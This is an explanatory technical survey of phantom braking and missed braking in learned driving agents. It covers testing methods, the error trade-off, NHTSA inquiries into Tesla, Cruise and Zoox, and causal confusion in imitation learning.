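# Phantom braking and adversarial disturbances: how reliable learned driving agents are in simulation and on the road

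## What a learned driving agent is, and what counts as phantom braking

A learned driving agent is software that turns sensor input into driving actions and has learned at least part of its behaviour. It may be trained on recordings of human drivers, in a simulator, or both. Robotaxis run on such software, many driver-assistance systems in private cars contain some of it, and researchers build experimental agents that run only in simulation. The vehicle the agent drives is called the ego vehicle, and the function that maps the agent's observations to its actions is called its policy.

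Phantom braking is braking that the real scene does not require. The car slows, sometimes violently, for an obstacle that is absent or irrelevant. Engineers also call this false or unnecessary braking. The opposite fault is missed braking, where the agent brakes too weakly or not at all when the scene requires braking. Studying either fault alone makes little sense, because the simplest ways to eliminate one produce more of the other.

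### From the sensor to the brake

Most automated vehicles work in a cycle of perceiving, planning and acting (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, *MTBF Model for AVs*, 2022). In a modular stack, separate programs do these jobs. Perception turns camera images, radar echoes and lidar scans (lidar measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects, each with a position, a size, a speed and a class such as "car" or "pedestrian". A tracker links the objects from one frame to the next. Prediction estimates where they will go, planning picks a path and a speed, and control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake pressure. The learned parts are mainly at the front of this chain. The detector is usually a neural network, and prediction often uses one too, but the rule that triggers emergency braking may be a few lines of hand-written code.

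A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how such a chain can fail. An Uber test car hit a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reconstructed the output of each part of the software. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system classed her as a vehicle. The class then changed several times between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". At each change the software discarded her tracking history, and at every change but the last it predicted that she would stay where she was. When the class "vehicle" or "bicycle" held for a moment, it predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane. The predicted path did not put her fully in front of the car until 1.2 seconds before impact. The sensors had detected her in good time, so the failure lay in the later modules. Investigators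 could work this out because every module leaves an output that people can read. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a major advantage of modular designs.

An end-to-end agent replaces the chain with one trained model that goes from sensor data to a planned path or a control command. Many current models still have internal parts for detecting objects or mapping free space. They count as end-to-end, according to Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, because training shapes those parts around the final driving behaviour. Some agents output pedal and steering commands directly. More often they output waypoints, the positions that the car should reach at successive moments, and an ordinary controller follows them. Braking then appears as waypoints that lie closer together. Guan and colleagues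 warn that the choice of controller can hide weaknesses of the policy. An oversensitive controller can presumably also make a sound plan look like phantom braking.

Policies of this kind are trained in two ways. In imitation learning, the policy copies recorded expert driving. In reinforcement learning (RL), it improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Imitation has a well-known weakness, which Tampuu and colleagues call distribution shift. The policy learns from situations that the expert's driving led to, but on the road it must handle those that result from its own. If the expert always stayed in the middle of the lane, the data contain no examples of returning to it. Vision-language-action models (VLAs), a newer family, start from a model trained on images and text and extend it to output driving actions, sometimes after a passage of written reasoning.

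### When braking is unnecessary

Braking is phantom when nothing in the real scene requires it, whatever the agent perceives. If a detector outputs a pedestrian who does not exist and the planner stops the car, that is phantom braking, even though the planner responded correctly to its input. Oboril and colleagues likewise judge perception errors against the real scene. A Type I error makes the scene look more dangerous than it is, and a Type II error makes it look safer. Either one affects safety only if it changes the planner's decision, by causing an unnecessary emergency manoeuvre or preventing a necessary one. A false object in a neighbouring lane, for example, may not change that decision.

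It can be hard to decide whether a scene requires braking. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of a ball that rolls into the road. Slowing down is right on a residential street, where a child may follow the ball, but a sharp stop on a motorway may be riskier than hitting it. The criterion is clearer in simulation, because the same encounter can be run again with the car behaving differently. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) computes what would happen in each simulated encounter if the ego vehicle kept its speed, and classes the encounter as dangerous if the result is a collision. It also computes what an ideal braking system would achieve with the same brakes, so that unavoidable collisions do not count against the system under test. Real incidents cannot be rerun in this way, so judgements about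 them rest on video, logs and the driver's account.

"Panic response" is an informal term for an abrupt manoeuvre out of proportion to the real hazard, such as full braking, a swerve or a freeze. The term does not imply that the software feels fear. A panic response differs from phantom braking because it can begin with a real hazard, such as a car drifting slightly towards the lane. In that case the error is only in how strongly the agent reacts. Guan and colleagues note that a model trained too heavily to avoid immediate collisions may freeze or crawl.

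### What disturbs an agent

A sensor artefact is a misleading signal that nobody intended, such as a reflection, glare from a low sun, or the flicker of an electric sign.

An adversarial perturbation, by contrast, is a change that someone has chosen in order to make the agent fail. In the standard formulation the policy π receives an observation o and returns the action π(o). The attacker adds a change δ, so that the agent acts on o + δ. To keep the change small, the attacker accepts a limit on its size:

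‖δ‖ ≤ ε

For a camera image, ‖δ‖ might be the largest change to any single pixel, and ε the largest ‖δ‖ that the attacker allows. The attacker looks for the δ within this limit that makes π(o + δ) as harmful as possible. As ε grows, a harmful δ becomes easier for the attacker to find, but the change also becomes easier to notice. Attacks with physical objects need a different limit, such as the area of a printed patch. Some attacks alter the agent's actions instead of its observations.

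A disturbance is any outside change that pushes the agent off its normal course, typically an action by other traffic, such as a car cutting in or the car ahead braking without warning. The sensor readings may be accurate in these cases and some braking may be necessary, so the test is whether the agent responded too strongly, too weakly or too late.

These origins require different statistics. The number of occurrences per thousand kilometres is a sensible measure for artefacts. An attacker deliberately looks for the worst case, so a low average error rate is only weak evidence that an agent will withstand an attack.

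### Ways of testing

An open-loop test scores the agent's output without carrying it out. The usual method is to replay a recorded drive and compare the agent's plan with what the human driver did. This needs few resources and is exactly repeatable. But if the agent commands a full stop at one frame, the next frame still shows the street as recorded from a car moving at normal speed. Guan and colleagues note that such a test cannot measure how the agent recovers from its own mistakes.

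An open-loop test can still show what a planner is sensitive to. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) describes one on 1,440 recorded moments, in which a planner named PDM-Closed received object lists with the errors of either a low-compute detector or a full one. The choice of detector changed the planner's safety score at 45 of those moments, but at only 6 when the false objects were removed and the missed ones remained. For this planner, false objects mattered far more than missed ones, perhaps partly because the test entered every false object as a stationary object on the road.

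A closed-loop test, in which the agent's actions change what it observes next, requires a simulator. Many of the experiments in this field use CARLA, which renders artificial streets from three-dimensional models and produces camera images and lidar scans from them. Researchers can repeat a dangerous scene thousands of times and know exactly where every object is. But the scenes are less realistic than real streets, so an agent may fail on a rendered image for reasons that wouldn't arise on the road, or pass because the rendered street is less cluttered than a real one.

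Other simulators use recordings of real drives to reconstruct the street and its vehicles as a three-dimensional scene, then render views from positions the recording car never took. Textures and lighting look real, but the picture tends to degrade as the ego vehicle moves away from the recorded path. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, only scores plans on real sensor recordings, and the surrounding traffic does not react. World models are learned generators of driving scenes, and *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) credits them with producing rare conditions that ordinary logs lack. Any generated picture may contain flaws that cause the agent to brake.

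A perception error model avoids pictures altogether. It simulates the mistakes of a perception system instead of its sensors. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, write W for the objects that really surround the car and W̃ for the objects that the perception system outputs, so that

W̃ = W + E

where E is the error. A simulator already knows W. The error model adds a plausible E, and the driving policy responds to W + E as it would to the output of a real detector. E can contain missing objects, invented objects, wrong classes and wrong positions, and it has to develop over time as real errors do. Piazzoni and colleagues fitted such models to the errors of Apollo, an open-source driving system, on a public dataset of real drives. This needs far less computing than rendering every sensor.

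In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) applied the same principle to hostile errors. They added false objects to the detector's output, or deleted real ones, and observed how two simple handwritten controllers responded. On the motorway, a phantom obstacle triggered emergency braking in 41.8 percent of runs, which they said created a significant risk of a rear-end collision. When the car ahead vanished from the output for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3 percent of runs ended in a crash.

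An error model is limited to the kinds of error that somebody has measured or thought of. The method also needs an object list to corrupt, so it suits a modular stack, but many end-to-end agents have no such list where an error could be inserted.

### One false alarm in fourteen hours

Detectors process many frames a second, so even a tiny error rate per frame can cause repeated phantom braking. A detector that runs 20 times a second processes 72,000 frames an hour. If it produces a false obstacle once in a million frames and the car brakes each time, the car brakes for nothing about once every 14 hours of driving. Among a thousand such cars driving at once, this would happen about every 50 seconds.

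The obvious remedy is to brake only if the obstacle appears in two consecutive frames. But errors in neighbouring frames are not independent, because a reflection that fools the detector in one frame is still there a twentieth of a second later. If errors were independent, two in a row would occur once in a trillion frames, or about once in 1,600 years, and no real system comes close to that. If a false obstacle instead has an even chance of surviving into each further frame, a two-frame rule lets through half of the false alarms, or one every 28 hours, and a three-frame rule lets through a quarter, or one every 56 hours. A steady reflection would pass such a rule however many frames it required.

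The simulation by Ganiuly and colleagues fits this more modest picture. Requiring three consecutive frames cut false emergency braking by 63.7 percent. They argue that safety controllers depend on the unstated assumption that perception errors are rare, short and largely unrelated over time, and that an attacker can violate every part of it. For the same reason, the safety analysis in *The missing link* (2021) considers patterns of error over several frames as well as the error rate per frame.

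Waiting also delays braking for real obstacles. At 20 frames a second, a three-frame rule adds a tolerable delay of two frames, or 0.1 seconds, in which a car at 30 m/s travels 3 metres. The emergency monitor of Pan and colleagues scans 10 times a second and requires two or three consecutive scans, which adds 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, but it brakes at once for an obstacle that is already close and blocks much of the path.

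Uber's test car delayed braking for much longer. When its software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. According to the NTSB, Uber added this pause because it was concerned about false alarms. In the Tempe crash, the pause began 1.2 seconds before impact, and the car travelled about 19 metres during it. The design also ruled out full braking when it could only make a collision less severe, and by then the permitted braking could no longer prevent one.

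In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker keeps a stopped car on its list until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, and five further misses lead to a crash. This nine-frame memory protects against missed braking, but it would also keep a false object on the list after the detector had stopped reporting it.

### Trading one fault for the other

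A little decision theory shows what a designer is choosing. Let p be the probability, given the sensor data, that the obstacle is real. Let M be the harm of failing to brake for a real obstacle and F the harm of braking for nothing. Braking is the better choice when pM exceeds (1 − p)F, that is, when

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false stop, the car should brake as soon as p, the probability that the obstacle is real, passes 1 percent. But 99 of every 100 stops made right at that threshold would be phantom braking, which passengers and the drivers behind them would not tolerate.

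Makers of automatic emergency braking, by contrast, tune their systems for an extremely low rate of false alarms and accept a much higher rate of misses, according to Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018) in *Vision Zero*. The systems usually wait until the time to collision (the time until impact if both road users keep their present speed and course) has fallen to between one and two seconds. All three writers worked at Mobileye, which supplies such systems, and were arguing for a different kind of product that brakes earlier and more gently. Their reasoning holds regardless of the product. A gentle false stop does less harm, which lowers F and lets the system react to weaker evidence.

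An end-to-end agent usually has no threshold that an engineer could adjust to balance needless braking against failing to brake. The agent learns that balance in training, and it depends on how often and in what circumstances the recorded drivers braked, or on how large the reward function's penalty for a collision was compared with its penalty for a needless stop.

A designer who has a fixed detector and can only move its threshold must trade unnecessary braking against missed braking, but better evidence can reduce both. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) presents a method that computes where an unseen object would change the planned action and examines those parts of the image at high resolution. On 155 braking routes in CARLA, the method produced fewer unnecessary hard-braking events than the reference system and missed the fewest events that called for braking.

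### The car behind

The harm of a false stop depends largely on who is following. A Tesla driver interviewed for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) recalled that the car suddenly slowed from 80 to about 40 miles per hour and was almost hit from behind.

Take a car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) that brakes for nothing and slows by 12 m/s, to 18 m/s. The driver behind, also at 30 m/s, copies the manoeuvre exactly but 1.5 seconds later. The follower therefore spends 1.5 seconds longer at the higher speed, and the gap shrinks by

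12 m/s × 1.5 s = 18 m

With a starting gap of 30 metres, 12 metres remain. With a starting gap of 15 metres, the cars collide.

How hard the first car brakes does not affect this calculation, but it determines whether the follower can avoid a collision by braking harder than the first car. At 8 m/s², the rate of a full emergency stop, the first car has finished slowing by the time the second driver reacts. A follower who started 15 metres behind now has 6 metres left and is closing at 12 m/s. Avoiding contact would take a deceleration of 12 m/s², more than tyres normally deliver on a dry road. If the first car slows at 3 m/s² instead, the same follower needs only about 3.5 m/s², which is firm but ordinary braking.

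Oboril and colleagues, who worked at Intel and Mobileye, found a similar threshold for German motorways. At 130 km/h, a false alarm that causes one second of emergency braking leads to a collision with serious injuries only if the next car follows at less than 20 metres, a time gap of 0.55 seconds. This is close to the 0.5 seconds of the 15-metre follower above. They concluded that false alarms matter much less than misses on such roads, and left false alarms out of the rest of their calculation. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) likewise treats false braking as harmless, although it acknowledges that in reality false braking can injure passengers and cause a crash with the car behind. This simplification is reasonable for traffic that keeps its distance, but in dense traffic, where half-second gaps are common, it leaves out the cases in which phantom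 braking hurts people.

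## Unexpected braking on public roads: Tesla, Cruise and Zoox

Most public evidence about phantom braking in real traffic comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency. NHTSA takes complaints from car owners, requires manufacturers to report certain crashes, and can investigate a suspected defect and press for a recall. Since 2021 it has handled cases of unexpected braking in private Teslas and in Cruise and Zoox robotaxis. For Tesla, NHTSA counted mainly complaints, and for Cruise it counted hard-braking events from the company's data, so neither number is a count of phantom braking.

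### A recall three days after an update

Tesla's driver-assistance package, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla released a new version to owners with early access to the test software. By the next morning, some were reporting false collision warnings and false emergency braking.

According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), the new software could break communication between a car's two computer chips when the parked car left a standby mode in which one chip had been asleep. The neural networks that process video on the affected chip then ran less consistently than they should and could output negative velocities for nearby vehicles.

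Tesla did not explain what a negative velocity means here, but the networks probably measured a vehicle as coming towards the Tesla when it was moving with the traffic. Such an error can cause phantom braking even when the detected car is real. Suppose a Tesla is 40 metres behind another car and both travel at 30 m/s, so the gap is constant. If the network outputs −5 m/s for the car ahead, the software computes a closing speed of 35 m/s and a time to collision of 40/35, or about 1.1 seconds, which is short enough to trigger emergency braking.

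According to Tesla, the networks gave bad output because of how the car's computer was running them, not because of what they had learned. The fault would presumably not have appeared in a test that ran the same networks on recorded video on a properly working computer, or in a simulator that didn't model a chip waking up.

Tesla reacted within hours. It cancelled the release for cars that had not yet installed it, put some cars back on older software, and switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking on affected cars. Switching these off stopped the false alarms, but it also meant the cars would not brake automatically in a real emergency. By Sunday evening the engineers could reproduce the fault reliably. Tesla released a corrected version on Monday and decided on Tuesday to recall 11,704 cars. When it filed the recall papers on Friday, all but 17 of them had the new software.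 Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

The recall dealt with one bug in one release. On 2 November, NHTSA received one of many similar complaints about unexpected braking, this one from the owner of a 2021 Model 3 without FSD. The owner wrote that the car had braked for no reason "since day one" under adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead, and that another vehicle had almost hit it from behind three times (vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11439075* (2021), a third-party copy of the complaint).

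### The inquiry into 695,000 Teslas

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, on 16 February 2022. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) cites as grounds 354 complaints in nine months about Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars of model years 2021 and 2022. Owners said the cars slowed suddenly at highway speed, without warning, apparently at random, and often several times in one drive. The agency estimated that there were 416,000 of these cars, and the estimate later rose to 695,000.

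The inquiry lasted more than four years. NHTSA's second set of questions, *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024), asked about 148 video clips classed as false-positive slowdowns in an earlier investigation. For each clip, the agency requested the peak and average deceleration, the duration, and the speed before and after. An outsider would need these numbers to judge how dangerous the events were. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asked the agency to keep the marked parts of the company's final answer secret permanently, arguing that they would help competitors and that "nefarious actors" could use them to smear the brand.

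NHTSA closed the case without a recall in *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), dated 29 June, and announced the decision on 2 July. In a typical report, the car lost 10 to 20 mph at highway speed within one to three seconds, with no vehicle ahead in its lane. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars neither came to a complete stop nor left their lanes. The agency found no collisions and noted that reports had dwindled since Tesla issued two software updates to address the problem in February and March 2022. It concluded that the demonstrated hazard was low, but added that closing the inquiry was not a finding that no defect exists.

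The decelerations in that description range from a gentle 1.5 m/s² (10 mph lost over three seconds) to 8.9 m/s² (20 mph lost in one second), which is as hard as a full emergency stop. By the calculation in the previous section, a driver behind who brakes the same way 1.5 seconds later loses 7 to 13 metres of gap. NHTSA judged that the cars behind did not lose enough distance to cause a collision, which is plausible for drivers who keep a normal highway distance but less so for tailgaters.

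NHTSA had also narrowed its definition of the defect by the end. Its 2024 letter to Tesla listed unnecessary emergency braking and false collision alerts among the alleged defects. In the closing document, the agency treated the defect as separate from automatic emergency braking and limited it to slowing under cruise control, Autopilot (Tesla's older driver-assistance system) or FSD. The fault behind the 2021 recall would therefore have fallen outside the final definition.

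It is unclear whether the move to cameras caused the braking. In mid-2021 Tesla stopped combining camera images with radar in these models and relied on cameras alone. Radar measures an object's speed directly and is unaffected by shadows, whereas a camera system has to infer speed and distance from images. A system without radar therefore has one fewer way to check whether a dark patch is an obstacle. A later section covers researchers' tests of Tesla cameras with projected images. NHTSA wrote only that Tesla's data showed "some behavior that aligned with the transition". The timing is also ambiguous, because the agency dated the rise in complaints to November 2021, several months after the sensor change but only days after the recall had made the news.

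### What a count of complaints measures

News reports summed up the case as a fall from 300 complaints to three. The 300 in Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) is evidently rounded from the 314 that NHTSA reported when it closed the case. The agency had reported 354 on the day it opened the case and has not explained the difference. A letter from NHTSA (2022) to Tesla gives one more figure, from May 2022.

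| Period | Complaints to NHTSA |
|---|---|
| Running total at the end of 2021 | 99 |
| Running total on 16 February 2022, when the inquiry opened | 314 |
| Running total on 4 May 2022 | 758 |
| During 2024 | 45 |
| During 2025 | 19 |
| 1 January to 29 June 2026 | 3 |
| Total at closure | 1,182 |

The first three figures are running totals and the next three are counts for single periods, so 300, 45, 19 and 3 do not form one series. Reports still fell steeply, from more than 400 in the eleven weeks after the inquiry opened to 45 in all of 2024.

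The complaints from those eleven weeks are hard to treat as a measure of how often the cars braked. Tesla released its two corrective updates at around the beginning of this period, so if complaints tracked events, they should have levelled off. Instead the total more than doubled. NHTSA observed that complaints coincided with the recall, the opening of the inquiry and the media coverage. The owner who wrote in November 2021 said they had noticed the recall and recognised the symptom. The publicity presumably increased reporting rather than braking, because owners who had been putting up with the problem learned that they could report it.

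Owners may also stop reporting faults that still occur once a story leaves the news. Some get used to the braking, some stop using cruise control, and some sell the car. The inquiry also covered only two model years, so a 2024 Tesla that braked for a shadow would not have added to the count. NHTSA asked Tesla for data on 2023 and 2024 cars as a comparison, but its closing document contains no result for them. The updates may well have fixed most of the problem, but the complaints cannot establish that.

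A single complaint can also cover many events. In *NHTSA Complaint #11467841*, the owner of a 2022 Model 3 in Utah reported two to five unexpected brakings in every 30 miles of highway driving, over about six months. If that owner drove 3,000 highway miles in the period, the complaint represents 200 to 500 brakings. Most people never write to a regulator, and Tesla's files held 25,731 reports of the problem, about 22 times as many as NHTSA had received. The agency also counts 3,547 unique vehicles but doesn't explain which reports that count covers. If it covers all 25,731, each affected car accounts for about seven reports on average.

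Complaints are nearly useless for estimating the rate of false braking, because that requires the number of false brakings and the number of miles driven with the system on, and neither is public. They are good evidence that false braking happens, since thousands of owners had little reason to invent the same story about an empty road. They also describe what it looks like from the driver's seat.

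The reports also give some information about severity. After removing duplicates, NHTSA identified no collision among roughly 25,900 reports. Drivers who crash have more reason to complain than drivers who are only startled, so crashes should be overrepresented. If one in a thousand reported events had ended in a collision, about 26 crashes should have appeared.

However, this argument depends on crash data that probably miss some cases. When a car brakes for no reason and another hits it from behind, police and insurers tend to look first at the driver behind. In a separate analysis of crashes that involved Autopilot, NHTSA set aside 165 of 956 crashes because another vehicle was at fault. That analysis had a different purpose, but a rear-end crash after phantom braking could easily be classified the same way. The NTSB (2026) has criticised the lack of any federal requirement for cars with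 partial automation to record data, and found that manufacturers are not sufficiently aware of crashes in which such systems were operating.

### Two Teslas that stopped on freeways

In October 2025, two drivers died in Teslas that were standing still in a freeway lane. NHTSA's investigation covered neither car because both were 2020 models.

In the first crash, at about 9.25 p.m. on 6 October, a Model 3 was stationary in the centre eastbound lane of Interstate 4 in Florida when a lorry tried to avoid it, clipped its rear and overturned. The impact pushed the Tesla into a second lorry, and the Tesla's 43-year-old driver died at the scene. The Florida Highway Patrol did not know why the car had stopped, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *1 dead after crash between 2 tractor trailers, Tesla on I-4* (2025). In the second crash, shortly after 3 a.m. on 31 October, a Ford pickup ran into the back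 of a Model 3 that had stopped on the Loop 202 freeway in Mesa, Arizona.

Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, linked the crashes to driver assistance. According to Electrek, US manufacturers must report a crash if a driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of the impact and the crash killed someone, injured someone or left a vehicle needing a tow. NHTSA publishes these reports with many fields blacked out. In *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway*, Electrek describes matching the Florida crash to one of them by the place, month, model, fatal outcome and a time within minutes of the one police gave. In that report, Tesla listed the system as "Verified Engaged", the car as stopped and its speed as 0 mph. Electrek found the same entries for the Arizona crash, according to The Next Web's *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*.

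Police established that the Florida car had stopped, and Tesla established that a driver-assistance system was on. Electrek matched the two accounts to the same car, and the match looks sound. Nobody has publicly established whether the system was Autopilot or FSD. Tesla withheld the software version and the description of the crash as confidential business information, and the file doesn't distinguish between the two systems without them. The headline of Gizmodo's *Another Tesla on Autopilot Stopped on Freeway, Driver Died* therefore names Autopilot without enough public evidence. Tesla did not answer Gizmodo's request for comment.

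Electrek calls phantom braking the obvious candidate but concedes that a medical emergency, with the system holding the car, would also fit. The system may also have stopped on purpose. The version of FSD that the Netherlands approved in April 2026 brings the car to a controlled stop if the driver ignores repeated warnings to pay attention. The Next Web points out that this too leaves a stationary car in a live lane. OECD's *Intoxicated Driver Relies on Tesla Autopilot, Car Stops on Florida Highway* (2026), a machine-written summary in its database of AI incidents, describes such a case. A heavily intoxicated woman switched on Autopilot to get home and fell asleep, and the car eventually stopped on the highway because she was not responding.

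A stop of that kind isn't phantom braking in the usual sense, because the system is responding to a real problem inside the car. Whether a traffic lane is an acceptable place to stop is a separate and serious design question. The 30-second window also makes a crash reportable if the driver braked to a halt, and so switched the system off, shortly before the impact.

In the complaints from NHTSA's inquiry, the cars slowed by 10 to 20 mph but did not stop completely, which is weak evidence that a full stop is a different kind of event. The drivers were awake and usually pressed the accelerator, so nobody knows how far the cars would have slowed if the drivers hadn't pressed it.

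### Cruise: braking for traffic behind

In the robotaxi cases, unlike the Tesla ones, real road users were close by, often behind the vehicle. In December 2022 NHTSA opened an inquiry into vehicles from Cruise, the robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors, after three crashes. In each, according to NHTSA's *Autonomous Driving System* (2022), another road user approached quickly from behind, the Cruise vehicle braked hard in response, and the other road user ran into it. Two people were injured. The inquiry also covered driverless Cruise vehicles that stopped in lanes or junctions and stayed there.

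Braking because somebody is coming up fast from behind seems perverse. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) lists three ways in which it could happen:

- The software wrongly predicted where a close follower would go next.
- The follower was so close that the sensors measured it less precisely.
- The software reacted to a supposed danger ahead that had nothing to do with the follower.

The filing does not go into detail on the first of these, but it could happen as follows. A motorcyclist who closes in quickly may be about to overtake. If the prediction module expects the rider to cut in just ahead, the planner brakes to make room. If the rider stays behind instead, the braking removes the space the rider needs. The error would then lie in the prediction rather than the planning. Cruise repaired perception, prediction and planning, but did not state which of the faulty parts were learned.

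NHTSA had examined 7,632 hard-braking events by the time it closed the inquiry in August 2024, according to its *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024). It concluded that Cruise vehicles had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a "vulnerable road user", which includes cyclists, motorcyclists and pedestrians. These figures don't give the crash rate for unnecessary stops, because the agency selected the events by thresholds such as the rate of deceleration, "without regard to the appropriateness of the braking". An unknown share of the events were correct responses to children, red-light runners and other real hazards, so the risk per unnecessary stop could be a good deal higher than the overall rate of one crash per 763 events.

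Cruise told NHTSA that its vehicles braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers did, and that software updates had already reduced the number further. In July 2024 the agency still asked it to file a recall. Cruise did so in August "in the interest of resolving" the inquiry, but said it disagreed. It acknowledged eight collisions that might be related, two fewer than NHTSA had counted. The recall covered all 1,194 vehicles in the US fleet and required no new work, because the updates that served as the remedy were already installed.

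Cruise's comparison with human drivers may be accurate, but an average over all driving is a poor measure of the risk when a car brakes with a motorcycle three metres behind it, which is the situation in which people were hurt. A human driver who brakes hard is usually reacting to something ahead that the person behind may also see.

### Zoox: two motorcyclists in five days

Zoox, owned by Amazon, had a similar problem and described two crashes in its recall filing. On 24 April 2024, one of its test cars was driving itself in Las Vegas with a safety driver aboard when the software braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside. A motorcyclist behind was accelerating at that moment, apparently to overtake, and hit the car. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between the lanes ran into the back of another Zoox test car.

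NHTSA opened an inquiry on 10 May. Its *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2024) records that both crashes happened in daylight with the cars in autonomous mode, and that both riders had minor injuries. Carscoops reported that the agency considered the risk especially acute for people behind a Zoox vehicle because they cannot reasonably anticipate such braking.

Zoox traced the problem to two situations, according to Claims Journal (2025). In one, the traffic light has just turned green and a cyclist is in or near an adjacent crosswalk. In the other, a motorcyclist or cyclist is approaching rapidly from behind, and the software wrongly predicts a collision. In both cases the vehicle braked hard for real road users that it had detected correctly, so a filter against false objects would not have helped. The error came later, in the forecast or in the choice of how hard to brake.

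The inquiry ended on 31 March 2025. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) attributed four collisions in part to the Zoox vehicles. All four involved a vulnerable road user, and three caused an injury. Zoox had recalled the software on 258 vehicles earlier that month, though the driverless vehicles had received the fix by 7 November 2024 (NHTSA, 2025). As with Cruise and with Tesla in 2021, the recall documented a repair the company had already made.

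A newer Zoox recall concerns the opposite fault, failing to react to a real hazard. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), filed in July, Zoox reported that the software on 105 driverless robotaxis might fail to detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at the scene of an emergency. Smoke makes it hard to avoid both kinds of error, because a car that has learned not to hold up traffic by stopping for steam from manholes may also ignore smoke and drive into a fire.

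### When nobody aboard can override the brake

The Tesla owners who complained usually ended the braking by pressing the accelerator. A passenger in a driverless robotaxi can't do that, and Zoox's purpose-built vehicles have no conventional manual controls (The Robot Report, *Zoox issues voluntary software recall for 258 vehicles*, 2025). This probably makes false braking more dangerous in one respect, but the first three Cruise crashes and both of the Zoox crashes in April 2024 happened with a safety driver in the car.

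A short calculation suggests why the safety drivers did not prevent them. Suppose a robotaxi travels at 13 m/s (47 km/h), and a motorcycle is 10 metres behind and 3 m/s faster. The robotaxi brakes at 6 m/s². If the rider does not react, the gap in metres after t seconds is

10 − 3t − 3t²

which reaches zero after 1.4 seconds. A safety driver has to notice the braking, decide that it is unnecessary, and move a foot to the accelerator. If that takes 1.5 seconds, the motorcycle has already hit the car. The rider has no more time than the safety driver. An override can cut short a long false stop, but it comes too late when the follower is this close, and so the software has to take the traffic behind into account before it brakes.

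A driver makes a larger difference once the car has stopped. In the reports that led to the Cruise inquiry, the three hard-braking crashes happened under human supervision, while the vehicles that got stuck had no human supervisor aboard. That makes sense, since a person at the wheel can drive on. NHTSA warned that a stranded vehicle without a driver may block ambulances and fire engines, push other traffic into oncoming lanes, or leave passengers to get out in the middle of the road.

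None of the immobilisations that NHTSA reviewed led to a crash or an injury. The agency thought the risk depended heavily on where the vehicle stood and how visible it was, for instance whether its hazard lights came on. Cruise operated mostly on city streets. The two stationary Teslas show how much worse the same situation can be on a freeway, whatever made those cars stop. They also show that a car with driver assistance is in effect driverless while its driver is asleep or unconscious and cannot override it, even though it was not designed to drive without one.

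The evidence is also different when a car has no driver. NHTSA received no owner complaints about Cruise or Zoox, because the companies own the vehicles and nobody is at the wheel. Investigators worked from the companies' data instead. These data can record the time and deceleration of every hard stop, and news coverage does not inflate them. But they do not include a judgement about whether the road was clear, which a Tesla owner's complaint does, even if that judgement may be unreliable. To judge the 7,632 logged events, somebody would have to reconstruct each scene and decide what a reasonable driver would have done.

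## Imitation-trained drivers that stop without a reason

An agent trained by imitation can brake, or fail to move off, on a clear road with accurate sensors. The fault comes from the training recordings, which contain what the expert driver did but not why. It can occur without a software bug like Tesla's in 2021, a motorcycle close behind, or the kind of printed patch described in a later section.

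### A brake light mistaken for a reason to brake

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration. Two identical networks learn from the same recordings of a driver, but one receives the camera images with the dashboard masked out. A light on the dashboard comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Both networks copy the recorded driver accurately. On the road, only the network trained without the dashboard drives well, because the other has learned to brake only when the light is on.

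In the recordings, the light predicts braking almost perfectly. If the driver brakes for a pedestrian and holds the pedal for four seconds, or 40 frames at 10 frames a second, the light is on in practically all 40. The pedestrian is a harder clue to use, because people also stand at the kerb in thousands of frames where the driver rightly keeps going. Training reduces the average error over all frames, and relying on the light is the easiest way to do that. But when the network drives, no human presses the pedal. The light is off, so the network doesn't brake, which keeps the light off, and the car hits the pedestrian. By the same rule, once anything has applied the brake, the light is on and the network keeps braking after the road has cleared.

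In the notation of de Haan and colleagues, X is what the agent observes and A is the expert's action. Imitation learning estimates p(A | X), the probability of an action given an observation in the recordings. A robust policy needs p(A | do(X)), where do(X) means that somebody sets the observation from outside. For the light, these are far apart:

p(brake | light on) ≈ 1

p(brake | do(light on)) = p(brake)

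If a mechanic switches the light on by hand, the driver brakes no more often, but ordinary recordings contain no such intervention. A test on held-out recordings can't expose the fault either, because the light predicts braking there too.

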